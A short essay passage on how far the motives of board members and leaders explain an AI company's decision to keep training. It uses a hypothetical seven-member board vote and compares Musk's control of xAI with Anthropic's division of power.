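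Suppose a board of seven votes five to two to keep training. Three of the five want the profits, and the other two believe that careless rivals would take the company's place. If those rivals verifiably stopped, the two would change sides and the motion would fail three to four. If a buyer offered the other three as much money to stop, the motion would fail two to five. The five have no shared motive, so it would be misleading to call the company either greedy or public-spirited. But we can still answer Frankfurt's question of whether it would have gone ahead anyway, because it would have stopped if either group had got what it wanted.

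How well a leader's reasons explain a company's actions depends on how the company makes decisions. Musk's reasons explain much of what xAI did in 2023, because he founded and controlled it. Anthropic divides power among founders, trustees and directors, so Amodei's essays are good evidence of what he believes but only partial evidence of why the company acts as it does.
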